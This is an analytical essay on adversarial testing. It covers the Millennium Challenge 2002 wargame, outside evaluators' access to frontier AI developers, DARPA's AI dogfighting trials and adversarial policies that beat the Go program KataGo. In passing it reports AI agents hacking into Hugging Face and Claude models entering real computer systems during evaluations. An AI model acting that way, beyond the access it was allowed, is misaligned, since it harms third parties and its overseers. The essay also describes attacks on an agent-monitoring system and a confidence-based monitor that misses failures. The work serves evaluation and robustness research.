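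Kernan denied that anyone had fixed the result in advance. According to *Largest Military Experiment to Test Transformation Theories*, an official news report from DVIDS, before the experiment he expected most of the things tested to work and some to fail. Afterwards he said that only two of the four main concepts were ready to go forward, and that operational net assessment and effects-based operations were not. This counts against the simplest version of the charge, that the command rigged the experiment to get all its ideas approved. But Zenko reports that senior officials told the press every major concept had been validated.

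The organisers' reasons for refusing chemical weapons are less convincing because they kept changing. On 29 July the exercise director told Van Riper that using nerve gas didn't fit the character he was playing. Van Riper replied in his report that the character, which the command's own staff had written, clearly would use it if Blue invaded. When Red asked again on 1 August, the controllers said Blue's response would involve information too highly classified for the exercise. In September Kernan cited aircraft schedules and training grounds. Each reason may have been true, but the changes made the rule hard for Red to challenge.

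### Legitimate and protective restrictions

A restriction on an opposing force is legitimate if it keeps a test safe or affordable. It is protective if it prevents a failure in what is being tested that the testers could safely have allowed and recorded. Both kinds exclude plausible opponents and can make the result look better than it should. Even when a restriction is legitimate, testers must therefore report what they left out and limit their claims accordingly.

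The landing shows how to separate practical limits from protective ones. Cancelling a real parachute drop because of a simulated missile would have wasted money and training. But the controllers could have let Red fire in the simulation, recorded the aircraft it shot down and flown the drop anyway. The schedule justified going ahead with the drop, but not forbidding the shots. Refloating the fleet was reasonable for the same reason, provided the original losses stayed in the record, but cutting those losses to four was protective.

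A rule can also be fair for testing one ability while hiding a failure in another. If the command wanted to know how quickly a headquarters could plan a raid, the controllers could fairly tell Blue where the target was. But they could not then count the raid as evidence that Blue's intelligence could find people, because Blue had looked for the man and failed. The surrender of the two islands likewise removed evidence that Blue had too few troops in the right place.

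Rule changes made during play deserve particular suspicion. The organisers had too few staff to run the exercise around the clock, so they reasonably restricted attacks between nine at night and nine in the morning. By 29 July, two days after the strike, a new version of the rule let Blue but not Red start ground combat at night, a difference that the staff shortage doesn't explain.

Participants and historians still disagree about the experiment's value. In *Six Rules for Wargaming*, Gary Anderson, who had served on the red team, and Dilegge (2015) call it a "poster child for how not to design or run a wargame". Zenko argues that Congress's demands and unclear lines of authority made its flaws inevitable, but that it was still highly useful. Bell called the defeat a "eureka" moment and estimates that he later had at least 20 red teams set up. Both judgements can be right, because Bell learned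 from the attack of 27 July, even though the events that the controllers scripted provide very little evidence about the concept.

Van Riper gave six copies of his report to the command's leaders and heard nothing back. The public learned of his complaints when someone leaked one of his emails to the *Army Times*. A researcher requested the report in 2013, and the National Security Archive (2024) records that the Pentagon released part of it eleven years later, after five agencies reviewed it.

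### What a contest between people leaves out

Millennium Challenge tested a concept of war that people carried out, so it can't show how an autonomous weapon would behave. Blue's staff misread their intelligence, and their commander partly made up for it with his own judgement. Blue changed its tactics within days of the defeat, whereas a program with fixed parameters would repeat the same mistake until its developers changed it. Nobody can calculate a failure rate from the battle of 27 July because Blue fought it only once, but testers could run the same attack on a program a thousand times and measure how often it failed.

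The experiment came closest to autonomy in the ships' automated defences, which attacked civilian traffic in the simulation. Kernan attributed the attacks to a model designed for war on the open sea and said that real defences wouldn't behave that way. A test of autonomy should catch a weapon that can't tell an airliner from a missile, but the organisers switched the feature off instead of investigating it, so the episode is evidence only about the simulation.

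### Terms for outside testers of frontier models

The lessons about who controls a test apply more easily to AI testing. Much like Joint Forces Command, an AI developer that invites outsiders to test its models owns the thing under test, sets the rules and may suffer if the result is bad. American law makes operational testers independent of the officials who buy weapons, but no comparable law protects AI evaluators, and the companies choose who can test their models.

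Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit that assesses the abilities and risks of AI models, access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). This included the models' raw chains of thought, the working notes a model writes before it answers. The companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control. METR said the redactions hid nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

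Van Riper's criticisms of Millennium Challenge 2002 took 22 years to reach the public through official channels. METR, by contrast, has published criticism of a company that gave it access. Anthropic let METR see an unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. In May 2026, METR used non-public material to review another Anthropic report, on the risks of AI that automates AI research. METR concluded that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion, partly because a staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk.

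An investigation at OpenAI went less smoothly. After OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research investigated. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that they planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of the agents' transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. OpenAI redacted non-public information from their report, and the investigators edited its structure, emphasis and tone in response to the company's comments. They stood by their findings and said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed.

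They also said that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents influenced how they drafted and redacted the report. Van Riper had retired and could anger the command with little risk to himself, but an evaluator who needs access again has a reason to soften a report even before a company asks for changes.

Readers of test results also need to know whether the developer's safeguards were on. Tests with the safeguards off show what the model can do if someone gets round them, while tests with them on show what an ordinary user could get out of it, as in a bounty programme in which outsiders try to break one safeguard. A safeguard can also be the system under test. An employee of METR and one from Redwood spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal system for monitoring its agents and found several new vulnerabilities (METR, 2026).

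Some limits on outside testing are clearly legitimate. Anthropic suspended external cybersecurity tests after Claude models got into real computer systems during evaluations, according to Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents* (2026). Continuing the tests would have put third parties at risk. The company later resumed them with new controls.

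### Embedded evaluators since September 2026

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to bring independent evaluators into the company with access like an employee's. He said they should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to do the same. Later that month both companies signed a White House accord that included working with an outside auditor or evaluator. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) notes that the accord is voluntary and doesn't specify how the reviews should work.

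Anthropic's first choice, Faculty, drew criticism. Faculty is the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, and Anthropic will pay for the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Accenture and Anthropic already ran a joint business group. Evaluators had argued in an open letter against significant commercial ties of this kind.

The next dispute was over what evaluators could publish. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies wanted strict control over this. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all its discussions. It was letting evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish, but reserved the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports.

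The agreements that followed differ considerably. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* describes the one Anthropic announced with METR on 15 October. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, on OpenAI's agreements of 16 November. OpenAI also signed with METR; Goodfire, which analyses the inner workings of models; and Transluce, which will examine the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests.

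| Evaluator and company | Staff or time | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk evaluators; excludes customer data, legal advice and, in general, model architecture | No company veto; redactions only in narrow categories agreed beforehand |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six staff for four months | Selected public and unreleased models, saved versions from training, training data and monitoring records | Two reports; OpenAI may redact confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
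| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | Selected public and unreleased models, alignment tests and their results | No public results about models used only inside the company |

Restrictions on sharing customer data and legal advice are easy to justify. Model architecture is a harder case, because a leak could help a competitor but the information may matter for assessing risk. Anthropic says it will generally try to share such details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. METR is also allowed to say publicly that Anthropic's redactions went too far, and Apollo can explain how OpenAI's cuts affect its conclusions. Such rights, which Van Riper lacked, make a protective restriction much harder to hide.

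The limit on Transluce is more troubling, because the public will learn nothing from Transluce about models that developers use internally but never release. METR's project at OpenAI is also narrower than the broad survey of misbehaviour it had proposed. It covers only the company's largest reinforcement-learning run, though METR sets its own priorities within it. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the agreements fall well short of Altman's pledge. They are brief, they limit whom the evaluators can talk to, and none provides for checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

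Relations between OpenAI's staff and outsiders had already become tense. In October the company dismissed three safety researchers, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them told CNBC (*AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026) that they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One, Mikita Balesni, said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Under its agreement, Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo may report that OpenAI refused to confirm something, but it can't report what employees decided not to tell it.

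## Air combat programs from simulated dogfights to the X-62A

People played both sides in Millennium Challenge. In air combat tests that began in 2019, DARPA and the U.S. Air Force put a computer program on one side and varied its opponent. The earliest opponents were simple scripts. Later ones included rival programs, a human pilot in a simulator and, in 2023, human pilots in real F-16s. As the opponents became more realistic, each trial cost more and the testers published less about the results.

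### The AlphaDogfight Trials

DARPA wanted to know whether a program could learn to dogfight, or fight another aircraft at close range. It hired the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) to build a simulator and run a competition. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) is the organisers' account. DARPA chose eight entrants, including the large defence company Lockheed Martin, a university research institute and small companies such as Heron Systems. Each built an agent, a program that flew a simulated F-16 against a single opponent.

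APL built opponents of increasing difficulty. "Zombie" flew straight and level, like a cruise missile. "Rosie" made small changes in height and speed on a timer. "Bud" recognised the state of the fight and chose a scripted response. "AlphaMav0" had learned by fighting versions of itself. APL gave the teams its agents to train against before the first event. The early trials therefore measured performance against known opponents. There were five in the first round, according to Janes.

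In the November 2019 round, the entrants' agents struggled even to fly. By January 2020, pilots recognised basic fighter manoeuvres in their flying. The teams' agents fought each other in May and again in the August final, where Heron beat Lockheed by 16 kills to 4.

Heron's agent, Falco, then fought an F-16 instructor pilot with the call sign Banger and won all five fights. It usually hit him with accurate shots as the aircraft first passed each other. Aviation Week's report on the final, *DARPA*, describes how Banger changed tactics in the fifth fight and dived towards the minimum altitude, below which the simulator counted an aircraft as lost. This was a sensible weakness to test, because Heron's agents had dropped below that limit in almost half of defensive situations in earlier trials. The developers had since trained Falco to stay above it, and Banger lasted longer but still lost.

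Five wins in five fights leave a lot of room for doubt. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, the lowest credible win rate w is given by

w⁵ = 0.05, so w ≈ 0.55.

Based on the score alone, Falco might have beaten Banger in as few as 55 per cent of a long series of fights. The way it won suggests a higher figure, and so does the fact that Lockheed's agent also beat a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 instructor course 5–0. But the 55 per cent figure assumes the fights were independent, and Banger was learning from each one while the rules barred the agents from learning during the event.

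### What the simulator gave the agents

The simulator gave each agent its opponent's exact position, speed, orientation and remaining health, which no real sensor does. DeMay and colleagues themselves call this perfect information unrealistic. An enemy can jam a radar, release decoys or hide in cloud, but none of these tactics would have worked in the simulator, so it could not test agents against opponents who win by deception.

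APL designed Banger's virtual-reality display to give him information matching the agent's. The Decoder points out that he still had to take it in by eye, through a low-resolution headset. Unlike a pilot in a real fight, he didn't have to endure the physical strain of hard turns.

The simulator also simplified the gun. An agent did damage by keeping its opponent inside a narrow cone that extended 3,000 feet ahead of its nose, so it never had to decide when to fire. The simulator left out the safety rules of real training, which forbid pilots from passing within 500 feet of each other or shooting from nearly head-on. Colonel Daniel Javorsek, who managed the programme for DARPA, said both aircraft routinely broke these limits. Banger said years of obeying them had made him uncomfortable with such moves, and that the AI would exploit this. A pilot who had practised against Falco for a month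 could have been a much harder opponent.

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) reports that Lockheed's engineers found the same agent gave outputs differing by about one part in a million on different graphics processors. The differences built up over 50 decisions per simulated second and sometimes turned a win into a loss. The engineers dealt with this by cutting off the extra decimal places. Rounding cannot remove the far larger differences between a simulated F-16 and a real one.

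### Self-play and opponent pools

The leading agents, like the red model of Perez and colleagues, learned by reinforcement learning. This method produces a policy, which is a rule that assigns an action to each situation. The quality of the policy depends on the opponents the agent faces in training. An agent that trains against one fixed opponent may learn a trick that fails against any other.

In self-play, the agent fights copies of itself, so its opponent improves as it does. But an agent that trains only against its latest copy can cycle through the same strategies without becoming harder to beat. In rock-paper-scissors, it would learn paper to beat rock, then scissors to beat paper, then rock again. APL's simulator guarded against this by keeping a pool of earlier versions. The newest agent fought opponents from the pool, usually the more skilled ones, and once it won often enough,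 the simulator added a frozen copy of it to the pool.

Lockheed's team trained its agent through self-play and against 30 opponents, some of which imitated rival teams' agents. The team matched the agent more often with opponents that were difficult for it, but kept each opponent's share of the fights between 0.2 and 11.7 per cent. Heron trained Falco against a league of 102 agents with different rewards, control methods and network designs. Its lead developer, Benjamin Bell, credited the league with Falco's ability to beat any opponent "that we went against".

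Bell's qualification is important. Suppose opponent i takes up a share qᵢ of the training fights and the agent beats it with probability sᵢ. Training then tries to raise the average

W = q₁s₁ + q₂s₂ + … + qₖsₖ.

An opponent outside the pool has a share of zero, so the agent can lose to it every time without lowering W.

In a rock-paper-scissors pool where 90 per cent of players always choose rock and 10 per cent always choose paper, an agent that always plays paper wins nine games in ten and draws the rest. It would lose every game to a player who always chose scissors. A varied pool helps because an opponent outside it is more likely to resemble one inside, but the developers still have to think of the different strategies to include.

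Lockheed's results depended a lot on the opponent, and its test opponents were a poor guide to the final. Pope and colleagues chose their final version using three opponents that resembled earlier versions of rivals' agents. In 100 fights against each, it won 64, 62 and 65 and lost between 15 and 26, with some draws. It then lost to Heron's real agent by 16 to 4, although the starting positions were different and Heron may simply have built a better agent.

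A harder test is to freeze the finished agent and train a new opponent solely to beat it, as researchers later did with Go programs. Neither APL's nor Lockheed's account of the trials describes such a test.

### The X-62A flights

The competition led into DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme (ACE), which moved the agents into a real aircraft. The X-62A is a heavily modified two-seat F-16 that can imitate the handling of other aircraft. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory, agents from ACE and a second programme flew it in 12 tests between 1 and 16 December 2022. *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (2024) notes that the opponents and weapons in ACE's early flights were simulated.

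The Department of Defense counted 21 ACE test flights from December 2022 to September 2023, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024). That September, the agents flew against human pilots in ordinary F-16s. Kohler writes in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (2024) that the testers began with defensive manoeuvres before moving to attacks and nose-to-nose fights. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. DARPA says the flights continued in 2024.

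The X-62A carried safety pilots who could switch off the AI, though they never had to during the dogfights. Its software included "safety trips" meant to prevent collisions, flight outside the aircraft's limits and unauthorised use of weapons. The testers reported no violations of the training rules. If those were the rules Javorsek described in 2020, they ruled out many of the head-on shots that had won the simulated final. They also barred human opponents from risking a collision to win, as a desperate enemy might. The restriction was legitimate because there were people in both aircraft, but the tests provide no evidence of how the AI would perform against an enemy who ignored it.

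The software changed almost as often as the aircraft flew. TWZ's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* reports nearly daily reprogramming and changes to more than 100,000 lines of code, an average of about 4,800 lines per flight. Engineers loaded new agents from laptops beside the aircraft, and sometimes after take-off. Adapting this quickly is useful against an enemy who also adapts, but it means that the 21 flights did not all test the same system. Even if they had, 21 flights without a safety violation would be consistent with a true violation rate of up to 13 per cent per flight.

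Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, ACE's manager, declined to say who won the dogfights because the results were classified, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. Kohler's official account doesn't give the number of fights. Hefron said the agents consistently beat human pilots in simulation, but those simulations had no rule against breaking the aircraft by overloading it. In December 2023 Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, said after a DARPA briefing that "the AI wins routinely with the way they structured the test". He didn't say whether he meant flights or simulations.

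Brandon Tseng, the president of Shield AI, which bought Heron in 2021, told TWZ that its fighter agent won 99.9 per cent of engagements, but he didn't say which opponents it faced. Without that information, the figure can't support any conclusion about the agent's worst-case performance.

The Air Force has good reason to hide the details of any defeats, because an enemy could use them to plan an attack. It has less reason to hide the number of fights, or how many chances the human pilots had to return with a new tactic. Publishing those numbers would reveal little and would let outsiders judge how demanding the test was.

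Bill Gray, the test pilot school's chief test pilot, said dogfighting was "the problem to solve" so that the school could start testing machine learning in the air. Winning dogfights wasn't the programme's main aim. The flights are good evidence that learned software can control a fighter close to another aircraft while obeying safety rules.

### Who played the enemy in 2025 and 2026

Later tests used less capable opponents than the human pilots of 2023 because they were designed to answer different questions. In 2025, students at the test pilot school worked with Lockheed on Have Remy, a project to train agents to dodge missiles. Aerospace America reports that the team built dozens of agents, trained them in simplified simulations with randomly varied conditions, and picked at least five for about half a dozen live flights against a simulated missile. One agent surprised its crew by turning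 left with a right bank and a push, which left them floating out of their seats. The participants judged the project by whether the training carried over to a real aircraft, since no agent could have escaped in some scenarios.

In April 2026, the X-62A completed 27 AI-flown intercepts in eight flights, using a real infrared sensor to track a T-38 jet. Ryan notes in *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* (2026) that earlier autonomy tests had depended more on simulated target information. Using a real sensor removed some of the perfect knowledge that agents had been given since 2020. But Ryan calls the T-38 a target and doesn't describe any attempt by its pilot to escape or deceive the sensor. Ryan also doesn't say how many intercepts were attempted, so readers can't calculate a success rate.

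DARPA's next programme, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR), is meant for fights between several aircraft beyond visual range. It will use standard F-16s converted so that a pilot can flip a switch to hand control to an AI agent. The first flew under AI control in July 2026, with a pilot watching, according to DVIDS's *VENOM program progresses to piloted flights, autonomy tests* (2026). DARPA (2026) describes plans for more complex flights but doesn't say who will play the enemy.

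Even less is public about test opponents for the uncrewed combat aircraft that the Air Force wants to fly alongside its crewed fighters, though it expects to field more than a thousand of them. The Aviationist (2026) describes a video from the manufacturer Anduril of its YFQ-44A flying with a dummy missile. It covers only take-off, patrols along pre-set points, return and landing, none of which requires an opponent. If the Air Force lets these aircraft engage targets autonomously, Directive 3000.09 will require tests against adaptive adversaries before fielding.

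### Which opponents the tests covered

| Test | Opponent | Could the opponent change tactics between fights? | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First AlphaDogfight round, 2019 | APL's programs | No | Agents struggled to fly |
| AlphaDogfight final, 2020 | Rival program | No | Heron beat Lockheed 16–4 |
| AlphaDogfight human match, 2020 | Pilot in a simulator | Yes, over five fights | Heron won 5–0 |
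| X-62A, September 2023 | Pilots in F-16s | Yes, within safety rules | No safety violations; winner classified |
| Have Remy, 2025 | Simulated missile | No | Training carried over to flight |
| X-62A intercepts, April 2026 | Crewed T-38 | Not stated | 27 intercepts |

A more realistic opponent wasn't always more demanding. The T-38 was a real aircraft, but a target that flies predictably tests much less of a policy than a simulated opponent that fights back. Testers could report separately how closely an opponent resembled a real one and how freely it could try to win.

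The dogfights also covered a shrinking part of air warfare. The survey of air combat modelling says that combat beyond visual range has gradually become the main type as weapons and sensors have improved. Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* describes mock dogfights between AI-enabled aircraft as routine and combat beyond visual range as the next step. At long range, each side has to guess where the other is and what it intends, which gives a deceptive enemy far more opportunities to mislead. Success in close combat is therefore weak evidence of how well an AI would perform in the fights the Air Force is now preparing for.

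*Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) similarly criticizes the X-62A tests for lacking real-world sensors, contested environments and "non-cooperative adversaries", among other things. The April 2026 flights began to add real-world sensors.

### Costly flights and cheap queries

The aircraft in the dogfights cost $60 million each, according to Smithsonian Magazine (2024), and every live fight also needs crews, fuel, airspace and a safety plan. The April 2026 flights averaged 3.4 intercepts each. One well-known gradient attack runs 256,000 trials on a language model. Flying that many intercepts at the April rate would take about 76,000 flights, or nearly 800 years at eight flights a month.

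Simulation only partly closes this gap. Heron's agent trained on at least four billion examples, far more than a typical attack on a language model uses, but all of them came from a simulated F-16. A red team that sends half a million questions to a chatbot is testing the chatbot itself, so the developers know that any weakness it finds is real. An air combat tester who finds a weakness in simulation still has to determine whether it comes from the agent or the simulator.

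Running many trials doesn't guarantee a varied set of opponents. Perez and colleagues found that most of their red model's questions contained the same word. But many trials do let testers search for opponents nobody had thought of. Air combat testers could search thousands of enemy tactics in simulation and reserve flights for the most dangerous ones. Have Remy already used increasingly realistic simulations in a similar way, to narrow dozens of agents to the best few.

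A small number of flights would then go a long way. Suppose testers have 27 live fights and use them to try nine tactics three times each. If one of the tactics would beat the agent 90 per cent of the time, the chance that it wins at least one of its three fights is

1 − 0.1³ = 99.9 per cent.

Three fights are too few to measure a failure rate of one in a thousand, but they can expose a disastrous weakness if the opponent is able to exploit it. A simulator search for such tactics would still miss any that work in the air but not in the simulator, because it would discard them before anyone flew them. Some of the flights should therefore go to human pilots who are free to try their own ideas and to fly again after seeing how the agent responds.

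## Go programs beaten by adversaries trained against them

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. The adversary won over 97 per cent of its games against KataGo set to play at a superhuman level, but a novice could beat the adversary.

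In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. A player captures a connected group of stones by filling every empty point next to it, and wins by controlling more of the board. The Go program KataGo combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, with a search through possible future moves. Users measure the search in visits, roughly the number of positions KataGo examines before each move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo plays better than any human when it uses more than about 128 visits.

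Go is a clean experiment because the adversary can only place a stone or pass, like any other player. KataGo's losses therefore cannot be due to a faulty sensor, a poor simulator or an unfair weapon.

### Training against a fixed copy

The adversary could submit any board position to KataGo's network and read the output, but it had no access to the parameters, which stayed fixed throughout. This is close to the middle of the three levels of access that Nasr and colleagues describe. Wang and colleagues point out that anyone attacking a program has this kind of access if they can run their own copy of it.

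KataGo had learned by playing itself, whereas the adversary trained by playing KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. An untrained program would lose every game to KataGo at full strength, so the researchers started the adversary against early, weak versions. Each time it won often enough, they switched it to a stronger version or let KataGo search more.

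The first adversary needed only 0.13 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo. It won 99.9 per cent of games when KataGo played without search, by getting it to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead. After the researchers added a rule against early passing, this adversary lost all 1,000 games in the next test. But the rule created a new weakness, because passing is the best move in some positions, and another adversary learned to set those positions up.

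The main adversary trained against the repaired program, using about 2,220 GPU-days of computing. A GPU-day here is one day's work by a V100, a data-centre graphics processor. Wang and colleagues estimated that this was 14 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo, and a later estimate was 10 per cent. The adversary played about a million games, compared with KataGo's 57 million.

The follow-up study, *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024), reports that the adversary made little headway for a few hundred GPU-days and then abruptly found a strategy that worked against deep search. A red team with a smaller budget might have stopped before then and reported that it had found no serious weakness.

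### Win rates and the ring of stones

The adversary won all 1,000 games against KataGo without search and 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 visits. It won 82 per cent at a million visits and 72 per cent at ten million. These last two figures come from only 50 games each, so the true rates could differ from them by about ten points. More search helps KataGo, but it isn't a practical defence because ten million visits take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

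In the earlier notation, s(a) is the chance that KataGo beats opponent a. It is close to 1 for the best human players and about 0.03 for this adversary at 4,096 visits. KataGo's worst-case robustness at that setting is therefore at most about 3 per cent, regardless of how well it does against other opponents.

The adversary sets a trap by placing a small group of stones that seems lost. KataGo surrounds the group with a ring of its own stones, which the adversary then slowly encloses from outside and captures. For much of this time, KataGo could save the ring with simple moves that Wang and colleagues think a person with a few months' experience might find. But KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture, so a safety monitor that relied on this estimate would have raised no alarm.

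David Wu, who created KataGo, suggested that such programs struggle to judge groups of stones that form a loop. These groups are very rare in normal play, so the weakness would barely affect a program's average results in normal games.

The adversary is otherwise a poor player. One of the researchers, a Go novice, beat it. It also played more than 2,300 games on a public server, which ranked it at about 17 kyu, a novice's grade. Testing KataGo against ever stronger opponents would therefore have been the wrong way to find this adversary.

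Tseng and colleagues trained two new Go programs from scratch, and both lost more often to the original adversary as they grew stronger. A weak program can sometimes survive an attack by accident. The Go expert on Wang's team thought a very early version of KataGo escaped one attack because it made many needless defensive moves, as human beginners do.

### Transfer to other programs and to people

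The adversary had trained only against KataGo, but it also won 8 of 132 games (6.1 per cent) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5 per cent) against ELF OpenGo, two other programs that play better than any human. These rates are low, partly because the adversary still predicted its opponents' moves with KataGo's network.

People adapted the method much better. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the adversary's games and learned to set the trap without a computer's help. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on the public server, a version of KataGo that someone else ran. Pelrine also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other players have since used the trap against several programs, including FineArt, a closed-source program from the Chinese company Tencent.

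Pelrine exploited the weakness without the frozen copy that the researchers had needed to discover it. Keeping a system secret therefore offers limited protection if it shares a weakness with a system that attackers can download.

### Training on known attacks

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08 per cent of its training games from positions in which the trap was already under way. This worked against the original adversary, which lost 94.1 per cent of 2,000 games to the May 2023 network playing without search, according to the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days against the improved networks, and it won 47 per cent of games at 4,096 visits with a slightly different version of the trap.

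Tseng and colleagues trained two new adversaries against KataGo's network of December 2023. The first won 65 per cent of games at 4,096 visits with another ring of stones. The second won 91 per cent at 512 visits by a different method, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason and a rule against repeating positions stops it from recapturing. In February 2024 the developers added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training. By May the first adversary's win rate had dropped to 3 per cent and the second's to zero.

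The researchers then trained one more adversary, starting from an older one. It used a larger ring and won 75 per cent of games against the May network at 4,096 visits. At the same depth of search, the network lost 3 per cent of games to an attack from its training, so it had overfitted to known attacks.

The new attack also took little compute to train: 293 GPU-days of additional training, or about 0.7 per cent of the compute used to train KataGo's network by then. The figure rises to 9 per cent if it includes all the training of the earlier adversaries the attack was developed from, but an attacker who already has those adversaries needs only the additional training.

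### Nine rounds of attack and repair

KataGo's developers may have repaired it too slowly and with too few examples, so the researchers built their own defended version. In each round they trained KataGo against the latest adversary, in games that made up 18 per cent of its training, and then trained the adversary against the repaired KataGo. After nine rounds the program lost only a low single-digit percentage of games to the attacks it had trained on.

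The ninth adversary, which the program had never faced in training, won 59 per cent of games at 4,096 visits and 42 per cent at 65,536. The researchers also trained two adversaries without access to the intermediate versions, much like held-out attacks. These won 81 and 91 per cent of games at 512 visits but only 4 and 5 per cent at 4,096. The original adversary had beaten the unrepaired KataGo in 97 per cent of games at 4,096 visits, so the repairs had helped. If the researchers had trained only these two adversaries, they might have concluded that the program was nearly safe with enough search.

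All these adversaries used some form of the ring. People who understand one version can defend against all of them, but the program learned to resist only particular versions, not the tactic in general.

The repairs also reduced KataGo's ordinary skill: the unrepaired version won 66 per cent of its games against the final defended one. Training the defender through all nine rounds took 282 GPU-days, but training the adversaries took 5,114, or 18 times as much. Tseng and colleagues take some hope from how little compute it takes to defend against any fixed attack. But a defender who wants to be ready before an attack also needs the compute to find the attacks.

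### A different type of network

The vulnerable programs all used convolutional networks, which build a picture of the board from small neighbouring patches. Such a network might miss that a long chain of stones closes into a ring. To test this, the researchers trained a Go program that uses a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of an image directly. They estimate that it reached the level of top human players at 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals.

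Without further training, the original adversary won 2.5 per cent of games against the transformer-based program at 512 visits. After 409 more GPU-days of training, the adversary won 78 per cent at 65,536 visits. Convolution therefore can't be the whole explanation for the vulnerability, though the researchers don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better. They suspect self-play is a cause, because the program meets only opponents that share its blind spots.

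| Defence | Older adversaries' win rate | New adversary's win rate | New adversary's total training cost, relative to the defended program's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on known positions (May 2024 network) | 3% at 4,096 visits | 75% at 4,096; 56% at 65,536 | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair | Low single digits | 59% at 4,096; 42% at 65,536 | 26% |
| Vision transformer | 2.5% at 512 visits | 78% at 65,536 | 467% |

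The transformer's last figure is high because the program was small and took only 563 GPU-days to train, a quarter as many as the original adversary.

### Later work and open questions

These experiments do not show how KataGo's current networks would fare. The newest network tested dates from May 2024, when KataGo began releasing a larger, stronger design that the researchers did not attack. They report that a hybrid of the two network types, built by another group, handled ring positions better than a similar convolutional network but remained vulnerable.

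The computing needed to find attacks may be falling. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) contrasts the compute-intensive training of Go adversaries with MADRID, a method that needs no training, works with any type of agent, and searches for a varied set of situations in which the agent fails. Faster search helps attackers, but it could help defenders more, because finding attacks took nearly all the computing in the nine rounds of repair. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies adversarial policies to open systems with several parties, which resemble a road or a battlefield more than a board game does.

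Tseng and colleagues propose training against a much larger variety of attacks, or against populations of opponents. They also suggest letting the defender keep learning during an attack.

### From Go to weapons and language models

Both teams think their results matter beyond Go. Tseng and colleagues argue that it should be easy to build a robust Go program, because Go programs far surpass people, an attacker has few legal moves, and resisting attacks need not conflict with playing well. If robustness is this hard in Go, they expect it to be harder in open-ended applications. Wang and colleagues warn that similar failures in autonomous vehicles or automated trading could have dire consequences.

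High average skill does not guarantee good worst-case performance. A single counterexample is enough to prove this, and KataGo's losses to adversaries trained against it are an unusually clear one. A drone maker therefore can't cite a 99 per cent success rate as evidence that no opponent can reliably beat the drone.

The other claim, that drones and language models probably have equally serious weaknesses, is a prediction. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. The programs they attacked had also learned in similar ways, so their shared weakness may reflect one training method more than AI in general. And although an attacker has few moves to choose from in Go, the attackers in these experiments had perfect information, unlimited rematches and a victim that never changed, advantages they may not have elsewhere.

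| Advantage | Fielded drone | Public chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker sees everything the target sees | No | In part |
| He can try as often as he likes | Not in the field, but possibly on a captured copy | Largely, until the provider blocks him |
| The target stays the same | Between software updates | Until the provider changes the model or its filters |

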